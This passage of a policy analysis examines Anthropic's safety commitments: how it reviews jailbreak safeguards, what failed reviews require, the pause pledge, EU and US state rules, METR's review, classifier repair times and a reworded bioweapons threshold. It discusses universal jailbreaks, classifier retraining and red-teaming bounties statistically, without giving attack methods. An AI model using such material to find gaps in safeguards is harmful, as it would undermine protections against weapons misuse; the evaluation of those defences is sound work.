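More frequent reviews can also rush the work, as Anthropic found with its capability tests, and repeated looks at the same data produce more false alarms unless the developer corrects for the repetition. But not every review has to cover everything. A developer could test every platform's classifiers daily, check jailbreak and repair records monthly, and reconsider the whole safety argument twice a year. Combining these into one review would delay five-minute tests until six months of analysis was finished.

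### What a failed review must cause

Version 2.2 required Anthropic to restrict a model if it could not show that the safeguards met the standard. Anthropic could start with interim measures, such as blocking answers, switching to a less capable model in the affected domain, or making automatic monitoring more sensitive, if they gave the same level of assurance. If such measures were not enough, Anthropic had to withdraw the model and replace it with one below the capability threshold until it could meet the standard again.

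This was a strong promise, though Anthropic said it would act "promptly" rather than by a fixed deadline. It expected that it would rarely have to withdraw a model. It also committed to preparing for severe jailbreaks by writing emergency procedures and running exercises, including for cases where it would have to restrict access.

Failing to meet the Deployment Standard, which covers safeguards on the public service, would not have stopped training. Version 2.2's rule for pausing training depended instead on the Security Standard, which protects the model weights. Anthropic considered meeting that standard sufficient to continue training.

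The Safeguards Report was much weaker on consequences. Anthropic listed possible responses, such as stronger classifiers, larger bounties and better checks on its infrastructure, but called them illustrations "rather than commitments". The officer therefore had 30 days to respond appropriately, with no specific response decided in advance.

The choice matters because effective responses can also block harmless use. In one test, Anthropic retrained a classifier on variations of known jailbreaks. The share of later attacks that succeeded fell from 11% to 0.53%, but the share of harmless questions wrongly blocked in a difficult biology set rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic thought more training data could probably undo the rise. Still, a company that chooses its response after an alarm has a reason to prefer the one that inconveniences the fewest customers.

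A developer could settle this beforehand by attaching a response to each level of exposure. For example, it might make its classifiers stricter once exposure passed 10% over three months, block the whole subject area at 20%, and withdraw the model if any jailbreak stayed open for 30 days. These numbers are invented. The developer might need to depart from its plan in an emergency, but it would then have to explain why it had chosen a milder response than it had promised.

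Under version 3.4, no result in a Risk Report automatically requires Anthropic to withdraw a model. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide what to do. They need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust only if the decision to proceed relies heavily on the marginal risk argument, which is that Anthropic's models add relatively little to the danger from other companies' models.

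### The pause pledge

Until February 2026, Anthropic described its policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. But a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if a competitor passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

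Version 3.0 replaced the general promise with commitments that depend on competitors. In the current wording, Anthropic will delay development and deployment as needed if it has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It may stop delaying once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, Anthropic will delay until its own are at least as good.

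These commitments do not cover what happens when a competitor is close behind and careless, which is also when commercial pressure to continue is likely to be greatest.

The two promises to delay also have little to do with biological misuse of current models. "Highly capable" refers to a model that crosses Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. If a model could help a novice make a weapon but fell short of that threshold, even a complete failure of its classifiers would not trigger either promise. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances, and version 3.1 made explicit that the company remains free to do so.

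Anthropic made the change mainly because catastrophic risk depends on the whole industry. If one developer pauses while others continue with weak protections, the least careful companies set the pace of development, and the one that paused can no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

The argument is stronger for training than for a deployed system. A company that pauses training may lose its lead, but it probably won't lose it by blocking one subject area for two weeks while it repairs a classifier. A separate argument is that withdrawing a model does little good if attackers can move to an equally capable one with weaker safeguards. That may be true in some cases, but it depends on what other models can do at the time, and the company making the argument has a financial interest in keeping its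 model available.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi objects that the new policy broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. He describes flexibility as its fundamental design principle. His criticism is reasonable even if the new policy is wiser, because a promise to stop is useful mainly when stopping has become hard. If the company can rewrite the promise at that point, other people cannot safely plan around it.

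GovAI feared that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adequate countermeasures. It welcomed the added transparency of Risk Reports but noted that they still rely largely on what the company chooses to report. Overall, GovAI preferred the rewrite. That seems right for the general pledge, but Anthropic could have kept a narrower promise to restrict a deployed model whose safeguards had failed.

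### Pauses that companies chose

OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that it had paused internal deployment of a long-horizon model, one meant to work on a task for a long time. Staff were already using the model, so the pause is closer to the withdrawal required by version 2.2 than to OpenAI's later decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. However, withdrawing a model from employees is easier than withdrawing it from customers, because no outside business depends on it.

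HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* reports that in November 2026, Anthropic postponed the start of pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next generation of models from November to January 2027. It wanted to improve the protection of its weights and raise its alignment standards first. Anthropic also reassigned dozens of employees from developing new models to cybersecurity, monitoring and safeguards, and may extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January.

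The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the decision as precautionary and said no incident or well-founded concern had caused it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay from the same month, Amodei (2026) argues that the danger of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong".

Anthropic's delay shows that a company can be willing to slow down without a binding pledge. But Anthropic did not publish in advance what would cause such a delay, so outsiders can't predict when it would delay again. Stopping a model before training also costs much less than withdrawing one that customers already use.

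### What the law requires

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) comes closest to a legal version of the Monitoring criterion. Signing is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act already requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and following the code is one way to show compliance. Signatories must decide in advance how they will judge whether each risk is acceptable, normally by defining measurable tiers of risk, and must leave a safety margin. If a risk is not acceptable, they must take appropriate measures, which can include restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model.

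Signatories must also collect evidence after release, such as through user feedback, bug bounties or monitoring. They send the EU's AI Office a report on each model and must update it if they have reasonable grounds to believe that their justification for accepting the risk is no longer valid. A serious incident or a change in how people use the model could give them such grounds. For their most capable models, they must normally send an update at least every six months, even if nothing has gone wrong.

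The code therefore combines scheduled reviews with reviews after an event, and the results go to a regulator. It still lets each company propose its own tiers. A company could meet the requirement for measurable tiers by measuring what the model can do, without setting a limit on how often its safeguards may fail.

California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and review it at least once a year. If they change it materially, they must publish the new version with their reasons within 30 days. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

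SB 53 requires companies to keep the promises in their own frameworks, but it does not set an acceptable level of risk. Anthropic uses its Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025, to comply with SB 53, and describes its separate Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. A late Risk Report would therefore violate the voluntary policy but not necessarily California law.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows a similar approach with a shorter deadline for reporting incidents.

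| Rule | Event | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| EU code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days |
| EU code | A death | 10 days |
| EU code | Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |
| California | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
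| New York | Safety incident | 72 hours |

Most of these deadlines start after harm or a serious breach. A universal jailbreak that nobody had yet used to cause harm would probably not start any of them. An operating threshold should trigger a response earlier, because the harm it is meant to prevent could be a pandemic.

### Who can check

Anthropic gives its employees a larger role than it gives most outsiders. Under version 3.4, at least 200 of them receive the complete Risk Report, and staff with ordinary clearance receive a version with minimal redactions. Employees can report suspected violations anonymously, and the board gets quarterly updates on these reports. Many employees know enough to notice a false claim, though they also own part of the company or depend on it for their income.

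The Long-Term Benefit Trust is more independent. Anthropic describes its trustees as financially disinterested, and they can elect board members and, over time, appoint a majority of the board. The Trust can request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve or reject the proposed reviewers. But ordinary Risk Reports do not need its approval, and the reviews it requests may be private. The Trust also contributes closing commentary to a public benefit report that Anthropic (2026) intends to publish every year.

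Unless the Trust requests an outside review, Anthropic must arrange one only if the Risk Report covers a model that crosses the threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits information that an outside safety researcher would need to judge the overall risk. A report about biological safeguards on less capable models would not meet the first condition, however much Anthropic removed from it. Anthropic's transparency page describes Risk Reports as "subject to review by independent external parties", which could give readers the impression that every report gets an outside review.

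METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI models, published one such review, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. It examines Anthropic's February 2026 argument that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic's main evidence was a survey of 16 employees on whether Opus 4.6 could soon replace an entry-level researcher.

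The lowest probability employees could choose was "<50%", so someone who thought the chance was 40% would have given the same answer as someone who thought it was zero. Five employees initially gave answers that implied more risk. After contacting them, Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question. It also warned that following up only with people whose answers implied more risk could bias the results, though it saw no sign of strong pressure in this case.

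METR agreed that the risk was very low but found Anthropic's evidence for this inadequate. It relied instead on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field. It recommended a larger survey with more neutral wording and an option for probabilities below 1%. Anthropic was expected to correct its description of the survey in response.

METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion, but the survey behind it could not have distinguished a small risk from a large one. If Anthropic had agreed on the questions and the rule for follow-ups with METR before the survey, METR could have pointed out this problem while it was still easy to fix.

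The review also had limits. METR delivered its final versions 52 days after receiving the confidential evidence. It had signed a non-disclosure agreement, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although Anthropic removed nothing and let METR say publicly that a review was under way. METR did not examine the sections on chemical and biological weapons, so its findings have no bearing on Anthropic's claims about jailbreaks.

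The current policy gives future reviewers more freedom. They cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they may publish any criticism as long as they protect confidential information. Anthropic must send them the report within a week of giving it to the board and the Trust, and asks for their comments within 30 days. It hopes eventually to have the review finished before the board sees the report. Until then, reviewers will often comment on decisions the company has already made.

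About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it followed its policy's main procedures, but not of whether the results were good. The reviewer could confirm that a Risk Report came out on time even if every classifier described in it was failing. Illinois's SB 315 also provides for audits, which would be more useful if auditors could see when a developer learned of each problem, when it acted and how long the system was exposed in between. Auditors could compare those dates with a published time limit without expertise in biology.

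## How Anthropic's 2025 threshold held up

Anthropic predicted that highly effective public jailbreaks would be available on no more than 10–20% of days, assuming that they would seldom appear and that it would close them quickly. By February 2026, after about nine months with the live system, it had not learned of any public universal jailbreak, but repairs had been slower than it wanted.

### The evidence for quick repairs

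In May 2025, Anthropic said it could often repair a jailbreak within 1 to 10 days by adjusting its classifiers. It supported this with an experiment on about 16,000 prompts that red-teamers had sent to an earlier system. Researchers split the prompts in half by date. They had language models write variations on the jailbreaks in the earlier half, trained a new classifier on the variations, and tested it on the later half. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 11% to 0.53%.

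Splitting the prompts by date made sense, because a developer also has to use past attacks to stop future ones. A random split would have put near-copies from a single person's session into both halves, which would have made the new classifier look better than it was. But, as when Anthropic replayed old bounty attacks, the attackers had no chance to adapt to the new classifier, so the experiment doesn't show how long they would need to find another jailbreak.

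If the later half contained about 8,000 prompts, roughly 880 succeeded before the retraining and 42 afterwards. Those 42 could be spread across many techniques that had mostly stopped working, or they could all come from one technique that still worked. In the second case, attackers could still use that jailbreak despite the 20-fold improvement.

In another test before release, Anthropic applied known jailbreak techniques to 25 harmful biology questions, producing about 10,000 examples. Its system blocked 99.7% of them, all but about 30. This was fair evidence that the system would block most jailbreaks already in circulation, but not that it would block new ones.

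The retraining also made the classifier wrongly block more of the harmless questions in a difficult biology set, raising the share from 17.9% to 21.5%. If every repair added another 3.6 percentage points and Anthropic couldn't reverse the increases, five repairs would bring the share to about 36%. A developer in that position has a good reason to take longer over each repair.

### Why retraining is only part of a repair

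Anthropic could train a new classifier in 30 to 40 minutes and evaluate it in one or two hours. Together, these steps took at most two hours and 40 minutes, which is about 11% of a one-day repair and 1% of a ten-day repair. Training classifiers twice as fast would therefore barely shorten the time that jailbreaks stay open.

Remediation time also includes the work before and after training. Staff first have to reproduce the jailbreak, check how many questions it works on, judge how good the answers are, and choose a response. Anthropic said its choice and timetable would depend on how widely known the jailbreak was, how well it worked, what each response would cost, and how much it would inconvenience legitimate users. If the new classifier blocks too much, or a slightly reworded version of the jailbreak still works, staff have to start again. Anthropic acknowledged that deploying a finished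 classifier could take days more.

Anthropic also expected that retraining would not work at all against some attacks, which would require new types of defence. A few of these slow repairs could raise the average repair time well above ten days, even if Anthropic often finished sooner.

### What Anthropic reported in February 2026

Anthropic returned to its prediction in the February 2026 Risk Report, quoting the original passage. It was not aware of any publicly known universal jailbreak since launching the classifiers and the bounty in May 2025, and concluded that highly effective ones were rare.

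Bounty participants and outside red-teamers had privately reported other jailbreaks. Anthropic wrote that these "took longer to remediate than we had hoped". It had fixed all but the most recent, which it was still working on. It said it was trying to fix jailbreaks faster and would revisit the subject in its next Risk Report. It did not publish how many there had been, how long each had stayed open or how quickly it had hoped to fix them.

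Anthropic had also changed its description of rapid response. The February version repeats, almost word for word, the considerations that affect the choice of response, but omits the estimates of 1 to 10 days for adjustments and weeks to months for new defences. The company may only have been shortening the text, but the February report alone gives readers no repair time to compare with Anthropic's disappointment.

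In May 2025, Anthropic said that effective remedies were available for every jailbreak its testers had found. This claim is weaker than it may seem, because a remedy can work in a test long before it protects users.

### Why the repair times matter

By the rule of three, nine months without a public jailbreak imply that they appeared at a rate of at most about one every 90 days. At that rate, exposure stays below 20% only if each jailbreak is open for less than about 20 days on average, and below 10% only if the average is under 9.5 days. If Anthropic repaired jailbreaks within the 1 to 10 days it expected, the nine months would be good evidence for at least the looser end of its prediction. The strength of that evidence depends on the actual repair times, which Anthropic left out.

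This calculation favors Anthropic in one respect, because it is based on a constant rate of new jailbreaks even though Anthropic changed its classifiers repeatedly during those months.

On the other hand, Anthropic might repair a public jailbreak much faster than a private one. A method that anyone can look up is more urgent than one known only to a researcher who has signed a non-disclosure agreement. In an emergency, the company could also use crude measures, such as blocking a whole subject, that it would not use for a private report. This is plausible but untested, because no public jailbreak came to Anthropic's attention.

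The bounty probably reduces the number of public jailbreaks. Anthropic pays participants for the jailbreaks they find and forbids them to publish the methods, so a method that someone might once have posted on a forum now reaches the company privately. That makes the public safer, but it also means that the number of public jailbreaks partly depends on how well participants keep their findings secret. The private reports are better evidence of how strong the safeguards are.

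Slow repairs also weaken Anthropic's argument about attackers who find their own jailbreaks. In May 2025, Anthropic called this route unlikely because an attacker would have to find the jailbreak well before bounty participants or anyone who posts jailbreaks publicly, since Anthropic could repair it once it knew. By February, Anthropic called the route "plausible", though still less likely than the use of a public jailbreak. It now relied more on the fact that testers had found few universal jailbreaks, and on limited testing which suggested that most of these made the model's answers much worse.

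It added that many jailbreaks exploited overlapping weaknesses, so fixing a known one might also block others that nobody had reported. The overlap can also help attackers, because someone who finds a variation of a known jailbreak can keep using it until Anthropic fixes the underlying weakness. That person would get little of the sustained help that Anthropic thinks a novice needs if the fix took five days, but could get most of it if the fix took two months.

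### What Anthropic has published since

Anthropic published its next Risk Report on 14 August 2026, covering the period up to 15 July. Detailed accounts of the report by Zvi and The Next Web don't mention a repair time or the "1 day out of 5–10" figure. This is weak evidence that Anthropic dropped the subject, because Zvi passed over much of the discussion of classifiers, which mostly repeated earlier reports, and The Next Web concentrated on the contractor platforms. Anthropic may have kept or changed the figure.

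The missing classifiers on those platforms affect the February finding, because Anthropic had said that if an outage let harmful answers through, it would treat the outage much like a working universal jailbreak. The classifiers were off on the contractor platforms every day of the nine months that looked quiet. If those days count, exposure was far above 20%. Anthropic could reasonably reply that the gap was secret and open only to contractors, whereas anyone can use a public jailbreak. But it had never specified how many users an outage had to affect to count.

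In October 2026, Anthropic compared its automated red-teaming system with its bounties. It reported how quickly the system found attacks but not how long any jailbreak kept working.

Faster discovery could make slow repairs a bigger problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an automated system finds a new jailbreak every two days and that staff repair them one at a time, taking ten days each. After 60 days, the system will have found 30 jailbreaks and staff will have repaired six, leaving 24 open. The backlog would be smaller if one repair fixed several jailbreaks or staff worked on several at once. Either way, a developer that can find jailbreaks in a day or two has less excuse for not knowing how many are open.

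Anthropic has also become more cautious about promising results. In a February 2026 passage of its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic commits to keeping its protections at least as rigorous as they were then, but says it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers". One day in five to ten is a specific level of effectiveness, so the roadmap makes it hard to read as a commitment, though Anthropic could still offer it as a forecast.

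### Tests by government institutes

Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), have tested the classifiers. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, each evaluated several versions before deployment, on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic says the work produced "key findings" that helped it strengthen its protections. These pre-deployment tests could not show how quickly Anthropic would repair a system already in use.

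Zvi concludes from the August Risk Report that AISI is much better at finding new jailbreaks than the other channels Anthropic uses, and he doubts that even AISI is close to the limit of what attackers could find. In February, Anthropic had relied on its bounty and its threat intelligence vendors to learn which jailbreaks were available. If AISI finds many that those sources miss, their lack of reports was weaker evidence than it seemed.

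AISI's success is consistent with the 2025 prediction, because a novice cannot match a government institute's skill and Anthropic's figure covers only public jailbreaks. But the figure is narrow. The exposure fraction would still be zero even if AISI broke the classifiers every week and reported each method privately.

AISI could also supply the missing repair times. It knows when it reports a jailbreak, and it could retest it at intervals and publish how many days each one took to fix, without describing the methods. Anthropic would not have to reveal anything about its classifiers, and readers would no longer depend on the company's own account of its repairs.

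### Whether any result would have counted as failure

Over 270 days, Anthropic's prediction allowed between 27 and 54 days with a working public jailbreak. It knew of none. Other results would have been harder to classify:

| Days with a working public jailbreak, out of 270 | Exposure fraction | Position under the 2025 wording |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7% | Within the prediction |
| 50 | 19% | Within its looser end only |
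| 80 | 30% | Above the prediction, but perhaps not "far more frequently" |
| 200 | 74% | "Far more frequently", so Anthropic would "consider costly remediations" |

In 2025, Anthropic promised to investigate and take appropriate corrective action within 30 days of learning of a change that could materially weaken its case for the safeguards. Two hundred days of exposure would almost certainly have qualified. Eighty days would have shown that the forecast was wrong, but the officer in charge could have judged that the case still held. Anthropic had not committed to a particular remedy for either result. It could also have disputed the count, because it would have had to decide whether each jailbreak was "highly effective". In 2026, when it proposed a severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks, Anthropic wrote that there was "no agreed-upon framework" for describing a jailbreak's severity.

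The public record therefore supports the prediction about availability, as far as Anthropic could see. Anthropic's claim that it would notice frequent public jailbreaks and respond to them remains untested, since it found none. The expectation of quick repairs was the least accurate. Anthropic admitted that it had fallen short of its hopes, which is the nearest thing to a published failure, and the only stated consequences were an effort to improve and a promise to report again.

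Anthropic deserves some credit for disclosing this alongside the good news, since no outsider could have discovered it. But the February review would have been much more informative if the company had promised in May 2025 to close at least nine in ten privately reported universal jailbreaks within ten days, and all of them within 30. Anthropic would then have had to report a pass or a failure, and the unresolved jailbreak would have had a deadline.

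### The reworded threshold for novel weapons

The exposure figure appeared in a one-off report, so Anthropic could stop using it without announcing a change. Anthropic's capability thresholds are in a policy with numbered versions, and the company publishes marked-up comparisons for most revisions, so outsiders could see when it reworded one of the thresholds in 2026.

This threshold concerns novel chemical and biological weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. It mainly covers teams with some money and expert support, whereas CBRN-3 covered people with basic technical training. A model used to reach the threshold if it could "significantly help" such teams. Since version 3.3 of the policy took effect on 26 May 2026, a model has to be able to "functionally substitute" for the scarce human expertise that is now the main barrier to developing these weapons. Anthropic said it made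 the change "to better track the threat model of concern". ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' policies, lists the change as a clarification.

The two wordings can give different answers. Suppose a model lets a team's only virologist finish a year's work in eight months. The model has helped significantly, but the team still needs the virologist. Anthropic's wording is defensible because AI speeds up so much intellectual work that "significantly help" could soon describe almost any capable model. Zvi reports that Anthropic cites a study of 2025 models that found an uplift of 1.42 times. Gains of that size don't worry him much. He is more concerned about extreme acceleration or people becoming able to do things they could not do before.

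He still worries that Anthropic will now look only at models that replace experts. A team that has most of the necessary skills may be stuck on one problem, and a model that solves it could make an attack possible without replacing anyone. The new wording might not cover this case, though the old wording probably would.

The change matters because Anthropic's models were already close to the threshold. According to The Next Web, the August Risk Report acknowledges that the models may provide significant uplift to the relevant attackers but finds that they do not meet the new threshold. That conclusion would have been difficult to reach under the old wording. Anthropic changed the wording in May and released Mythos 5, one of its most capable models, in June.

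According to Zvi, Anthropic also quantifies this danger in the August report. It estimates a 1% to 10% chance that each potential attacker tries to develop such a weapon, a 1% to 10% chance that an attempt succeeds, and a 5% to 20% chance per decade that someone then uses the weapon or releases it by accident. Multiplying the lowest figures gives one in 200,000, and multiplying the highest gives one in 500. The overall estimates that Zvi quotes are ten times higher, from one in 20,000 to one in 50 per decade, which would fit about ten potential attackers. Zvi thinks several of the inputs are too low, and that a 2% chance per decade would already make this an extremely important risk.

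Anthropic could have based the threshold on these estimates, for instance by setting it at a doubling of the estimated chance of a successful attempt. Neither wording is tied to such an estimate, so nobody can tell how much more dangerous a model must be to "functionally substitute" for an expert than to "significantly help" one.

The old wording also remains in Anthropic's roadmap, even after its October update. Anthropic promises that once it determines its models could "significantly help" such teams, it will extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses. It also promises to identify the most worrying routes to an attack and share policy recommendations with political leaders. The August finding that the models may provide significant uplift comes close to triggering that promise, though it does not meet the policy's threshold.

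Anthropic may have done part of this anyway. Zvi calls the biology classifiers it imposed with Mythos 5 "draconian", and thinks the company took the danger very seriously while also moving the goalposts. But The Next Web notes that Anthropic loosened biology safeguards on one public model during the year. Anthropic did not simply follow the threshold when it tightened or loosened safeguards.

Zvi expects developers generally to change a threshold or find a way to ignore it if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. If a model seems dangerous without crossing the threshold, he expects them to treat it as though it had. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI seem to have made good release decisions so far, but he objects that companies commit in advance precisely because exceptions are easy to rationalise when they are rushing a release. He would let a developer loosen a rule on good evidence,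 with a much higher bar when a decision is pending.

His objection is persuasive even if the new wording is better. Outsiders cannot judge from Anthropic's one-line explanation whether it changed the threshold because the old one was badly designed or because its models were about to cross it. The company could have applied both wordings to its next few models and published the results, which would have shown whether the change spared any model from stricter requirements.
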